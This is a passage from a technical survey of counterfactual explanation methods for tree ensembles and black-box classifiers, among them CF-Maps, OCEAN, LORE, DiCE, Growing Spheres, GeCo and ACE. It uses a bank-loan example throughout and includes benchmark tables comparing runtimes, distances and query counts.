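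The proof that the result is optimal relies mainly on the fact that a box cannot be closer to the factual than a larger box that contains it. The distance to a group's enclosing box is therefore a lower bound on the distance to every box in the group. When the search stops, every unexamined box belongs to a group whose lower bound is at least the best distance found, so none can be closer. The argument holds for every Lₚ distance, including weighted ones. It also requires the extracted boxes to match the forest everywhere, which the born-again tree guarantees.

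Suppose the bank's original model also contains the small scheme that approves incomes of 3–4 with debts of 4–4.8. The index for "approve" now holds two boxes, at distances of 0.2 and 2.83 from the applicant. CF-Maps examines the scheme's box first, records 0.2 and stops, because no point in the other box is closer than 2.83. Random samples often missed the scheme, but CF-Maps cannot miss it because it reads the thresholds from the model.

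CF-Maps is named after a map of the input space that colours each input according to its nearest box of the wanted class. The map is a global explanation because it shows which approved box is nearest to each rejected applicant. The borders between colours are straight under L1 and L∞ but can be curved under L2, so CF-Maps searches for the nearest box instead of storing the borders.

As with Becker and colleagues' map, users can change the distance measure without rebuilding the index. They can also remove implausible boxes beforehand. Otherwise, the optimal counterfactual may well lie in a box that contains no real people.

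### Other methods that read the trees

*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) presents OCEAN, a method that also guarantees an optimal result but builds no map. OCEAN writes the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each level of each tree, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the counterfactual goes right or left. Further constraints ensure that the wanted class wins the vote and that the branches are compatible, so that one tree's branch cannot require an income above 6 while another's requires an income below 5. A solver then finds the input that satisfies all the constraints with the smallest change from the original.

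Earlier programs of this kind needed an integer variable for every leaf and every feature level. A forest of 100 trees with five levels of tests has up to 3,200 leaves, but OCEAN needs only 500 integer variables for its branches. It can also restrict the search to plausible inputs with an isolation forest, a separate set of trees that scores how unusual an input is. However, it requires a new program for every factual.

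Feature Tweaking, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, is a heuristic that looks for alternative paths in one tree at a time and tests whether they change the forest's decision. In the three-tree forest, the alternative path in tree A requires raising income to 5, which wins only one vote. The path in tree B requires cutting debt to 3, which also wins only one. The path in tree C requires cutting debt to 2, which wins the votes of B and C and is valid, at a distance of 3. The L2 optimum at (5, 3) combines the changes from A and B, so the heuristic can't find it from a single tree. If tree C instead required savings that the applicant lacks, each of the three changes would win only one vote and fail.

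LIRE, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), searches only "live" regions, those that contain training data. Its counterfactuals are always valid and share a region with at least one real case, but a closer counterfactual may exist in a region without data.

### How much optimality costs

Khouna and colleagues compared these methods on forests of 100 five-level trees, generating 1,000 counterfactuals per forest. They used data on breast cancer, criminal recidivism (COMPAS), credit risk (FICO), diabetes and wheat seeds, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table gives the times of the two exact methods in seconds. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the number of explanations after which CF-Maps has saved more time than its extra setup time.

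| Data set | CF-Maps: setup | CF-Maps: 1,000 explanations | OCEAN: setup | OCEAN: 1,000 explanations | Explanations to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 556.7 | 45.2 | 3.0 | 1,142.9 | 505 |
| COMPAS | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 618.7 | 1 |
| FICO | 0.9 | 17.6 | 5.9 | 1,273.0 | 1 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 467.5 | 32.1 | 13.9 | 42,983.2 | 11 |
| Seeds | 120.1 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 5,068.6 | 24 |

OCEAN is the better choice for a hospital that wants 20 explanations of a breast cancer model, because it takes about a second for each. For the diabetes forest, OCEAN takes 43 seconds per explanation. CF-Maps needs nearly eight minutes of setup there, but it takes less time in total after 11 explanations.

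Datasets with more features do not always take longer to set up. FICO has 23 features and takes less than a second, while Pima-Diabetes has 8 and takes far longer. FICO's features are all yes-or-no values, which a tree can cut in only one place, whereas the diabetes features are numbers that 100 trees can cut in many places. The diabetes index has about 4.5 million nodes and takes up 3.2 gigabytes, while the COMPAS index has 280 nodes. A search of the diabetes index still visits only about 711 nodes on average, so the difficulty is in building the index. Khouna and colleagues say that extracting the boxes is the main obstacle to using larger forests.

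The other three methods are heuristics, and DiCE is the only one of them that does not use the trees' structure. The next table gives the percentage of factuals for which each method found no valid counterfactual, the average distance as a multiple of the optimum, and the time in seconds for 1,000 explanations, including setup.

| Data set | LIRE: distance | LIRE: time | Feature Tweaking: failures | Feature Tweaking: distance | Feature Tweaking: time | DiCE: failures | DiCE: distance | DiCE: time |
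|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 2.3 | 5.2 | 93.2% | 1.6 | 106.9 | 2.2% | 2.8 | 1,950.8 |
| COMPAS | 1.1 | 3.2 | 41.4% | 1.0 | 239.4 | 15.1% | 1.0 | 1,482.8 |
| FICO | 1.3 | 56.6 | 63.0% | 1.0 | 731.9 | 16.6% | 1.3 | 1,884.7 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 2.4 | 18.3 | 79.3% | 3.2 | 177.6 | 1.0% | 4.4 | 1,278.4 |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 2.7 | 78.5% | 1.9 | 55.6 | 1.0% | 4.8 | 866.1 |

LIRE never failed. Feature Tweaking's distances look good on COMPAS and FICO, but they include only the cases where it succeeded, which were presumably easier. Its failure rate rose with forest size, from 56% with five trees to 79% with 100 on both Seeds and Pima-Diabetes. This is consistent with how the method works, since a change to the input that changes one tree's prediction has less effect on the forest's vote when there are more trees.

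The large distance ratios deserve some caution. Khouna and colleagues drew the factuals from a test set containing a fifth of the data, and added uniformly random inputs where there were too few. Seeds has only 210 records, so at least 950 of its 1,000 factuals were random, and about 850 were random for each of Breast-Cancer and Pima-Diabetes. LIRE is furthest from the optimum on these three data sets. A method that stays near real data will look poor when the factuals are unlike real data, so LIRE may do better for actual patients. Khouna and colleagues also wrote their own version of LIRE because they found no official one.

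A counterfactual with a larger total change can also change different features from the optimal one. In one of the paper's examples, the forest classifies a tissue sample as malignant from nine scores between 1 and 10. The optimal counterfactual lowers four scores by one point each, for a total change of 4, and leaves the score for bare nuclei at 10. LIRE's counterfactual lowers the bare nuclei score from 10 to 2 and changes three others, for a total change of 13. A doctor who saw only LIRE's counterfactual might conclude that the bare nuclei score determined the classification.

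Optimal answers can also change different features. For one benign sample, CF-Maps and OCEAN both found a total change of 8, but CF-Maps changed four scores and OCEAN changed five. Each method picks arbitrarily among tied optima. CF-Maps could list all the tied boxes, which would show the doctor that the choice of features was partly arbitrary.

All these guarantees require access to the forest itself. An applicant who can only query the bank's model cannot read its thresholds directly, and if the bank uses a neural network, there are no boxes to extract.

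### Trees fitted to a black box

Someone who cannot see inside a black box can train a decision tree on its predictions and read the tree instead. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, which fits a separate small tree around each factual, assuming that the decision boundary is simpler there than across the whole space.

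LORE creates the training points with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, recombines them and changes some at random. One run looks for points z with the factual's class and another for points with a different class. The score of a candidate in the second run is

[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + 1 − d(x, z) − [z = x],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the distance d lies between 0 and 1. The score rewards points that have another class and lie close to the factual, without being identical to it. The first run uses f(z) = f(x) instead. Each run begins with 500 copies of the factual and lasts ten generations, so one explanation can take about 10,000 queries.

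LORE then trains a decision tree on the 1,000 labelled points. The path that the factual follows becomes a rule explaining the decision. Every path to another class is a possible counterfactual rule, and LORE keeps those with the fewest conditions that the factual violates. In an example by Guidotti and colleagues, the tree denies a loan to a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800, because the applicant is a clerk, is at most 25, and has an income of at most 900. Of the four paths that lead to a loan, LORE returns the two on which the applicant violates only one condition. One requires an income above 900, and the other a different job. LORE turns a rule into a counterfactual point by moving the value that violates each condition just past the threshold, here to an income slightly above 900.

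These rules always hold in the tree, but they can fail in the model. This could happen for the applicant at (3, 5) under the bank's original rule. The score favours closeness to the applicant in both runs, so the rejected points may lie around (3, 5), with incomes up to 4, and the approved ones just inside the approved box, with incomes from 5.2 and debts below 3. One test, at an income of 4.6, would then separate the two groups perfectly, so the tree would need no test for debt. LORE would return the rule "approve if income is above 4.6" and the counterfactual (4.61, 5), which the bank rejects because the debt is still 5.

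Tests by Guidotti and colleagues suggest that such failures are common. They trained support vector machines, random forests and neural networks on census, recidivism and credit data. LORE's trees agreed almost perfectly with these models on the points used to train the trees (an F1 score of 0.993), and they gave the factual the right class 96% of the time. But on the counterfactual points read from the rules, the tree and the model agreed only about 59% of the time. The four other ways of generating the neighbourhood did worse, at between 35% and 50%. The gap is understandable because LORE places each counterfactual at a threshold, where a small error in the tree changes the class.

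One more query to the model would expose each failure. Guidotti and colleagues did not test a simple repair, which is to add the failed point to the training data and refit the tree. In the loan example, adding the rejected point at (4.61, 5) would force the tree to split on debt or move the income threshold, and a few repetitions might be enough. Becker and colleagues' method avoids the problem by returning only points that the model has put in another class.

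### Ranges and actions for groups

A rule tells an applicant more than a point does, because it gives a range to aim for. Someone who aims for exactly (5, 3) and ends up with a debt of 3.1 gets nothing. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, look for ranges that change the decision with high probability. Their method first seeks the smallest set S of features for which

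P(f(X) = y′ | the features outside S equal the factual's) ≥ π.

The method keeps some of the applicant's features fixed, lets the others vary as they do in the data, and requires that a large enough share of the resulting cases receive the wanted class. It then chooses an interval for each feature in S. These intervals must lead to the wanted class with at least a set probability, and the method selects those that cover the most real cases.

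In the loan example, changing one feature alone never helps, so S must contain both income and debt, and the ideal rule is an income of 5–8 with a debt of 0–3. However, with both features free, the probability compared with the threshold π is the share of all applicants that the bank approves. If applicants were spread evenly over the square, that share would be 14%, and with π at 0.9 the method would find no suitable set.

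Amoukou and Brunel fit a random forest to the black box's predictions on its training data. They use the forest to estimate the probabilities and take the intervals from its leaves. As with LORE, the rule describes a surrogate, so it may not hold for the black box. The leaves contain real cases, which helps keep the counterfactuals plausible.

Their regional rules each give a counterfactual explanation for a group of people whose features fall within the same ranges, instead of for one person. In their example, the rejected applicants are aged 20–30 and have salaries of 20,000–45,000. The rule for all of them is to reach a salary of 40,000–50,000 and a working week of 35–45 hours while keeping their other features within the group's limits. An auditor could compare the rules for different groups to see whether some have to do more than others to be accepted.

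Counterfactual Explanation Trees (CET), by Kanamori and colleagues (2022), divide the input space with a decision tree and assign everyone in a leaf the same action, a single set of changes, instead of a range. Suppose a group contains applicants with (income, debt) of (3, 5), (4, 4) and (2, 5), and the action is to raise income by 2 and cut debt by 2. The first applicant reaches (5, 3) and just qualifies. The second reaches (6, 2), moving twice as far as they would have to reach (5, 3). The third reaches (4, 3) and still gets no loan. A shared range of incomes from 5 and debts up to 3 would work for all three, but each applicant would have to calculate their own changes.

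Amoukou and Brunel compared both of their rules with CET and with AReS, which searches for group rules after sorting numerical features into bins. The black box was a set of 50 boosted trees. The table shows the percentage of test cases in each of the two classes for which the suggested change reversed the decision.

| Data set | Local rules | Regional rules | AReS | CET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 / 90 | 90 / 98 | 98 / 100 | 85 / 98 |
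| Breast cancer | 100 / 100 | 89 / 90 | 63 / 34 | 100 / 21 |
| Diabetes | 97 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 73 / 60 | 84 / 100 |

On breast cancer, regional rules score about ten percentage points lower than individual rules. The regional rules covered only 70% of the diabetes cases, and the rest received no suggestion. AReS covered 44% of the diabetes cases, while CET covers everyone by design. AReS and CET look worst on breast cancer, but Amoukou and Brunel report that both are very sensitive to settings such as the number of bins, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. AReS changed only three or four features on breast cancer, compared with nine for the regional rules.

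The ranges made the counterfactuals more tolerant of error. When Amoukou and Brunel added random noise to the suggested changes, the model's decision stayed the same in 98% of COMPAS cases and at least 96% of diabetes cases. They did not report the same test for the other methods.

### Exploring only the needed part of a tree

A tree fitted to samples has errors, and an exact tree for a complex model may be too large to build. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that avoids both problems for one class of models. It uses queries to follow selected paths through an exact tree without building the rest.

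The models must be monotone, meaning that raising a feature can never turn an approval into a rejection, after reversing the sign of features such as debt where lower is better. The bank's original rule meets this condition. The small scheme breaks it, because it approves (3.5, 4.4) but the bank rejects the same person with an income of 4.5. The algorithm also measures distance only by the number of changed features, the L0 distance.

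In yes-or-no form, the original rule uses two features, an income of at least 5 and a debt of at most 3, and the applicant has "no" for both. The bank ignores the other 98 features. The obvious method, which Blanc and colleagues call ball search, tries all 100 single changes and then up to 4,950 pairs until it finds that income and debt must change together.

Their algorithm looks instead for a certificate, a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the others are. "Income below 5" is a certificate for rejection, so income can be the first test in the tree. The applicant fails this test and arrives at a leaf. Any single change that reverses the decision must alter a feature tested on the way to that leaf, since otherwise the input would arrive at the same leaf. Income is the only such feature. The algorithm switches the answer to the income test to "yes", looks for a new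 certificate and finds debt. The applicant is still rejected, but switching debt as well leads to an approval. The algorithm never has to try changes to the 98 irrelevant features one by one.

Because the classifier is monotonic, the algorithm needs only two queries to check whether a branch has reached a leaf, however large the region. It sets all the untested features to their lowest values and then to their highest. If both inputs receive the same class, so does every input between them.

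The total number of queries is at most

S^O(Δ) · log d,

where d is the number of features, Δ is the number of changes in the nearest counterfactual, and S is the model's sensitivity. Sensitivity is the largest number of features that could each reverse the decision on their own, at whichever input has the most. It is 2 for the bank, because an approved applicant can lose the loan through either income or debt. The O in the exponent hides a constant factor. Ball search needs d^O(Δ) queries, so the gain is greatest when a model has many features but few matter at any one input. The algorithm succeeds with high probability and returns every optimal counterfactual for yes-or-no features.

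For numerical features, Blanc and colleagues' method returns only the sets of features to change. The applicant would learn that income and debt must both change, but not that (5, 3) is enough. Finding the amounts would require a further search along those features. They report no experiments, so the size of the hidden constants in practice is unknown.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. In their hard case, the model approves an input if more than Δ of S features are "yes", or if the "yes" features are exactly one secret combination of Δ features. An algorithm that starts from all "no" can find the secret combination only by trying combinations. With S = 20 and Δ = 3, there are 1,140 combinations, and the algorithm needs at least 569 queries for an even chance of success. The general lower bound is S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d), which has the same form as the upper bound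 except for constants in the exponent and how the two terms combine.

A separate lower bound on the number of queries applies to local search, which starts at the factual and changes exactly one feature of an earlier query each time. Suppose only one of 1,000 features affects the decision, and switching it from "no" to "yes" reverses the result. Local search can test only one new feature per query, so it needs at least 500 queries for an even chance of finding the right one. A method that can change many features at once needs only about ten, because it can switch half the candidates, check whether the decision changes, and keep halving. The bound also assumes that queries return only labels, so a search that receives scores may need fewer.

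## Searching by changing the input

Perturbation-based search can explain a single decision, such as a bank's rejection of an applicant, without mapping the whole input space. It starts from the applicant's own values, changes them, queries the model and uses the answer to choose the next change, until the model returns another class. It needs no access to a tree's thresholds, and the computation it requires does not have to double with every added feature. The methods differ mainly in what guides the next change, which may be the slope of the model's score, real cases of the other class, random sampling or a statistical model of the boundary.

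### Following the slope

Wachter and colleagues replaced the condition that the class must change with a penalty. Their method assumes that the model returns a score f(x′), such as a probability of approval, and it minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is now the wanted score instead of the wanted class. The first term measures how far the candidate's score is from y′, and the second how far the candidate has moved from the factual. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between them. If λ is small, staying near the factual costs less than reaching the wanted score. If it is very large, distance hardly counts.

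The method therefore solves the problem for one λ, then raises λ and solves it again, until the score is close enough to y′. It solves each problem with Adam, a gradient-descent algorithm often used to train neural networks, which changes the candidate in small steps that lower the objective. This search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so the method runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

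Take the bank's alternative rule, which approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt by at least 2. Suppose the model returns the score 0.5 + 0.1 × (income − debt − 2) and approves at 0.5 or above. The applicant at (3, 5) scores 0.1. With y′ set to 0.51 and the squared L2 distance, the solution moves along the diagonal towards (5, 3) as λ rises:

| λ | Solution | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | (4.03, 3.98) | 0.31 |
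| 450 | (4.85, 3.16) | 0.47 |
| 2,000 | (5, 3) | 0.50 |

The target y′ has to lie past the cut-off, but it should not be too far past it. With y′ at exactly 0.5, the search would approach (5, 3) but never reach it, because the distance term always pulls the solution back a little. With y′ = 1 and a large λ, the search would continue to about (7.5, 0.5), more than twice as far from the applicant as necessary.

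An outsider has to estimate the gradient, here by nudging each feature up and down by a small amount ε:

∂f/∂xₖ ≈ [f(x with xₖ + ε) − f(x with xₖ − ε)] / 2ε.

For the applicant's income and ε = 0.1, the two scores are 0.11 and 0.09, which gives a slope of 0.1. The slope for debt is −0.1. Each step needs two queries per feature, and a search can take thousands of steps. In *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019), a search of this type took 2,752 gradient steps on average for a neural network that classifies breast tumours from 30 features. At 60 queries per step, an outsider would need about 165,000 queries for one explanation. *GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) calls gradient methods "gray-box" because in practice they need the model's code.

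### When the surface is flat

The estimate fails if the bank returns only labels. Suppose the bank applies its original rule (income at least 5, debt at most 3) and returns 1 for "approve" and 0 for "reject". It returns 0 for all four test points around (3, 5), so both estimated slopes are 0. The prediction term is then the same in every direction, whatever the value of λ, and the distance term is smallest at the factual, so the search stalls at (3, 5).

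Random starting points help only if one of them lands in the approved rectangle, which fills 14% of the space. The point (7, 2) is inside it, but the prediction term is flat there too, so the distance term moves the candidate straight towards the applicant until it crosses the boundary at about (5.67, 3). A program that stored the last approved point would have a valid counterfactual. A binary search along the same line would have found it in about ten queries.

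Scores do not always solve the problem. A forest of three trees that reports its share of votes has only four possible scores, and a small change at (3, 5) changes none of the votes. *NICE* raises this as a serious objection to gradient methods for tabular data, where tree ensembles such as forests are often among the most accurate models.

### Several counterfactuals at once

One counterfactual may ask for something the applicant cannot do, so a choice is useful. Wachter and colleagues suggested keeping the different solutions that random starts produce. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead put variety into the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together and minimises

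(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K), with Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

The first two terms average the prediction and distance terms. The last term rewards variety, measured by the determinant of a table of similarities. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². It is 0 for identical counterfactuals, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.94 at a distance of 3, and it never exceeds 1. Moving the counterfactuals further apart therefore increases the reward by less and less, which keeps the search from pushing them to the corners of the space.

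Under the bank's alternative rule, the applicant at (3, 5) can move to (7, 5), (3, 1) or (5, 3). DiCE measures distance by dividing the difference in each numerical feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then averaging the results. If both deviations are 1, all three points are at distance 2. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. Leaving out the prediction loss, the objective that DiCE minimizes is then 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 for two copies of (5, 3), and 0.5 × 2 − 0.96 = 0.04 for the pair (7, 5) and (3, 1), because those two points are at distance 4 from each other. The pair, which gives the applicant a choice between more income and less debt, therefore scores much better.

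Mothilal and colleagues avoid setting a target too far past the boundary by using a hinge loss for the prediction, max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c))), where z is 1 if the wanted class is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. For an approval, this loss falls to zero once the probability reaches about 0.73, so it does not push the candidate towards higher probabilities. The small margin still leaves the candidate somewhat farther from the original input than one that only just crosses the boundary.

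DiCE starts its search from k random points and runs for at most 5,000 gradient steps. It then resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, for as long as the class stays the same, so that the counterfactuals change fewer features.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on neural networks trained on census, bail and two sets of credit data, with 500 inputs from each. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten per input. Random starts alone did about as well on one of the credit data sets. On the bail data, which have only one numerical feature, most of the ten counterfactuals from random starts were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals lay farther from the original inputs, as expected, since its objective rewards spreading out.

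This version of DiCE needs gradients, so it cannot make progress when the classifier returns only labels, for the same reason as the single search. The DiCE software package also offers three methods that only need to query the classifier. These are random sampling, a genetic algorithm, and a KD-tree that looks up training cases of the desired class.

### Taking the direction from real cases

Training data can guide the search when the model gives no direction. Van Looveren and Klaise add a term θ‖x′ − p‖² to the objective, where p is a prototype point that represents another class. For tabular data, their method queries the model to label a sample of training cases and builds a KD-tree for each class. It then finds the k-th nearest case to the factual in every other class and uses the closest of these as the prototype.

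Guiding the search with prototypes is meant to make counterfactuals more plausible as well as faster to find. In the example used to motivate the method, a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone lifts the prediction above that amount. The altered house still has the floor area of a cheaper one, so it does not resemble houses that are worth more. A prototype guides the search to change the other features too.

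Because the prototype supplies the direction, the method can drop the prediction term and use just one query per step, to check whether the class has changed. Suppose the prototype is an approved customer at (7, 1). With the squared L2 distance and the prototype term alone, the minimum lies a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of the way from the factual to the prototype. At θ = 3, the search moves toward (6, 2) and crosses the boundary at (5, 3). The method returns the valid point with the smallest change it has found, so the applicant gets a point just past (5, 3), even if the bank returns only labels. At θ = 0.5, the search settles at (4.33, 3.67), which the bank rejects, so the method finds no counterfactual.

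On the breast tumour data, using the prototype cut the average number of steps from 2,752 to 182 and the time from 2.68 seconds to 0.22. Each explanation then takes roughly 182 queries, plus 550 made once to label the training cases, compared with the 165,000 that estimated gradients would need. The test was small, with 19 inputs and five runs on each. Using the prototype also led to counterfactuals that changed more features. Van Looveren and Klaise regard that as reasonable here, since many of the 30 features describe the same attribute, and a tumour whose largest cell nuclei grow will usually have a larger average nucleus too.

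NICE relies on real cases even more heavily, because every value it changes comes from one of them. It first finds the nearest training case that has another class and that the model classifies correctly. It then copies one value at a time from this neighbour into the factual:

1. For each feature that still differs, make a candidate with the neighbour's value for that feature, and query the model.
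2. Keep the candidate with the highest reward.
3. Stop if its class has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the kept candidate.

Suppose the nearest approved customer is again at (7, 1). The first round tries (7, 5) and (3, 1), and the bank rejects both. The second round copies both values, giving (7, 1). This counterfactual is valid but 5.66 from the applicant, twice the minimum distance, because NICE copies whole values and cannot stop at an income of 5. For an applicant at (6, 5), copying only the debt gives (6, 1), which the bank approves, so the counterfactual leaves income unchanged.

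NICE always finds a counterfactual if the data contain a suitable neighbour, because in the worst case it ends with the neighbour itself. With m differing features, it tries at most m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 candidates, or 105 for 14 features, in addition to the queries that labelled the training data. SEDC, a similar method that grew out of Martens and Provost's word removal, copies each feature's mean or most common value instead of a neighbour's. SEDC isn't guaranteed to find a counterfactual, because a person with all of these values may still be in the original class.

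When the user wants sparsity, NICE rewards a change by how far it moves the score towards the other class, and when the user wants proximity, it divides that movement by the added distance. If the classifier returns only labels, every candidate that has not crossed the boundary earns the same reward, so NICE picks features in an arbitrary order, although the guarantee still holds.

*NICE* rewards plausibility by multiplying a change's progress in score by the fall in an autoencoder's error. If a change moves the score the wrong way and also makes the input less realistic, so that the error rises, both factors are negative and their product is positive. The formula therefore rewards a change that is bad on both counts. The paper acknowledges that mixtures of two real cases usually have larger errors than either case, but reports that the reward works well enough in practice.

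### Sampling in widening shells

In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), Laugel, Lesot and colleagues assume that the outsider has only the factual and the ability to query the classifier, without scores or data. Their method, Growing Spheres, draws n random points in a ball of radius η around the factual. If any point has a different class from the factual, the method halves η and draws again, until all the points share the factual's class. It then draws n points in each of a series of shells of thickness η, moving outward from the ball until it finds points with a different class. It keeps the one closest to the factual.

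With η = 1 and n = 100, the ball around (3, 5) and the first shell contain no approvals under the bank's original rule. The shell between distances 2 and 3 contains the nearest counterfactual, (5, 3), at a distance of 2.83. But approvals fill only 0.18% of that shell, so 100 sampled points miss them about five times in six. In the next shell approvals fill 5.6%, and a hit is almost certain. If the closest approved point sampled there is (5.4, 2.8), its distance is 3.26. More points or thinner shells would bring the result nearer to 2.83 but would require more calls to the classifier.

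A second phase tries to make the result sparse by restoring features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and querying the model after each. It stops when the class reverts and returns the last point that kept the new class. For (5.4, 2.8), debt changed less, but the bank rejects (5.4, 5), so both changes stay. For an applicant at (6, 5), the first phase might find (6.3, 2.8). Restoring income gives (6, 2.8), which the bank approves, so the applicant learns that changing the debt alone is enough.

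The second phase can fail because it stops at the first rejection. Suppose an applicant at (6, 3.2) needs only a slight cut in debt, and the first phase finds (6.4, 2.9). The method tries to restore debt first because debt changed by 0.3 and income by 0.4. The bank rejects that, so the method returns (6.4, 2.9), which includes an unnecessary rise in income.

Growing Spheres does well where the coarse map did badly, on the bank's small scheme, whose nearest approvals are only 0.2 away from (3, 5). It puts 100 points within a distance of 1, finds approvals among them and shrinks the ball, typically to a radius of 0.125. The next shell out then contains the nearest approvals. (The printed pseudo-code skips this shell and starts with the one after it, which looks like a slip.)

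The method can need many queries. Laugel and colleagues set η to 0.001 and n to 10,000 when they explained a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether a news article will be popular. With these settings, the method needs about 100 rounds and a million queries if the boundary is 0.1 away. It also suits only numerical features, because a shell of a given radius can't be drawn around a categorical value such as "married".

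### Evolving a population

GeCo, a system by Schleich and colleagues, uses a genetic algorithm, as LORE does, but returns the best candidates instead of fitting a tree to them. It starts with only the factual. Mutation gives a candidate new values for some features, and crossover combines the changes of two candidates. The search ends when the best k candidates are all valid and none of them came from the latest round.

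Crossover suits the loan example. Suppose mutation produces (5.5, 5) and (3, 2.5). The bank rejects both, but combining the first one's income with the second one's debt gives (5.5, 2.5), which it approves. If the model returns scores, selection can use them to identify both candidates as promising. With labels alone, selection cannot rank (5.5, 5) above any other rejected point, so the two are paired only by chance.

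GeCo measures distance as a weighted sum of the number of changed features, the average change and the largest change. It also prioritizes candidates with few changes, on the grounds that customers have little use for advice to change many things at once. This makes the enormous space of candidates manageable, as long as a counterfactual with few changes exists.

GeCo's other strength is that it lets users control plausibility and actionability. It takes new values only from a database of real cases, and the user can require that certain features, such as education and income, appear only in combinations that the database contains. The user can add further conditions in a small rule language. In one example, gender must stay the same, age can only rise, and a higher degree requires the age to rise by more than four years. A gradient search can easily fix a feature or limit its range, but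 a rule of the form "if this changes, that must change too" is much harder to build into a smooth objective.

GeCo examines thousands of candidates in a run. To save memory, it stores only the features in which each group of candidates differs from the factual. If it has the model's code, it also simplifies the model for each group. For candidates that differ from an applicant at (6, 5) only in debt, the bank's rule reduces to "debt at most 3", because the income test always passes. Schleich and colleagues report that the two techniques together make GeCo up to five times faster. An outsider can use only the first, because the second requires the model's code.

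Yin and Yang, in *CMACE*, a 2024 paper, use a more mathematical form of evolution called CMA-ES. It draws a cloud of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them, moves the centre of the cloud towards the best ones, and reshapes the cloud to stretch in the directions that brought improvement. The loss of a candidate is

‖x′ − x‖ + D · [f(x′) = f(x)],

where the bracket is 1 if the class is unchanged and 0 otherwise, and D is the largest distance from the factual to a training case of the wanted class. The loss itself needs only labels. But if every candidate in the cloud has the factual's class, they all pay the same penalty, and the ranking favours those closest to the factual. The cloud would then shrink back towards (3, 5), much as the gradient search does.

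CMACE prevents this by starting the cloud among real cases of the wanted class, giving more weight to those whose scores are near the cut-off. Under the bank's alternative rule, a customer at (5.5, 2.5) scores 0.6 and one at (7, 1) scores 0.9. If the weights fall off with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first customer gets 87% of the weight and the cloud starts at about (5.7, 2.3), close to the boundary. Yin and Yang argue that the starting centre belongs to the wanted class because all the selected cases do, which is true for the bank's rule but not for every classifier. The three-tree forest approves (1, 2) and (5, 3) but rejects the point halfway between them, (3, 2.5).

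Yin and Yang compared CMACE with FOCUS, a method for tree-based models that replaces each tree's abrupt splits with smooth curves and then follows the gradient. They used four data sets with numerical features, three types of model and two distance measures. CMACE's average distance was shorter in 22 of the 24 comparisons and equal in the other two, even though CMACE, unlike FOCUS, has no access to the trees. For random forests, its average L2 distance was 15–20% shorter. FOCUS does not guarantee the nearest counterfactual, so the comparison does not show how far CMACE is from the optimum.

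### Choosing each query with care

The methods above query the model freely. *ACE* is meant for cases where queries must be limited, such as when a bank rents its model from a company that charges for every answer. It uses all the answers so far to choose the single most useful next query, instead of trying thousands of points.

It begins with about 30 labelled points and fits its Gaussian process to them, which gives an estimated probability of approval, f̂(x′), at every other point. The estimate becomes less certain with distance from the points already queried. ACE combines the estimate with the distance to the factual in a cost:

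J(x′) = d(x, x′) + λ |f̂(x′) − 0.5| + penalties for changed features and for outliers.

The second term moves the search toward the estimated decision boundary, where the probability is 0.5. As in Wachter and colleagues' method, λ rises as the search proceeds. Unlike that method, ACE can evaluate J any number of times without querying the bank, because f̂ is its own model.

ACE next queries the point with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, J* − J(x′))], where J* is the lowest cost so far. Suppose J* is 3.5. One candidate almost certainly has a cost of 3.4, so its expected improvement is about 0.1. Another has a cost of either 2.5 or 4.7, with equal probability. Its average cost of 3.6 is worse than J*, but its expected improvement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, because a worse result uses up a query but leaves J* unchanged. ACE therefore tries the second candidate, adds the bank's answer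 to its data and fits the Gaussian process again. When λ has reached its limit, ACE scans a dense set of points with its own model, selects those closest to the estimated boundary and proposes the one nearest to the factual. It repeats the procedure until the proposals stop getting closer.

ACE first treats the codes for categorical features as continuous numbers. It then uses branch and bound to fix the codes at whole values, optimising the remaining numerical features each time.

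The paper compares ACE with Growing Spheres, BayCon and MOC for explaining random forests. Like ACE, BayCon uses Bayesian optimisation. MOC is a genetic algorithm that treats proximity, sparsity and other criteria as separate goals. The table shows averages over 100 inputs for the data sets with only numerical features. Distances are L2, calculated after dividing each feature by its standard deviation.

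| Data set (features) | Queries: ACE | Queries: BayCon | Queries: MOC | Queries: Growing Spheres | Distance: ACE | Distance: BayCon | Distance: MOC | Distance: Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood (4) | 63 | 1,091 | 504 | 30,633 | 1.83 | 0.82 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
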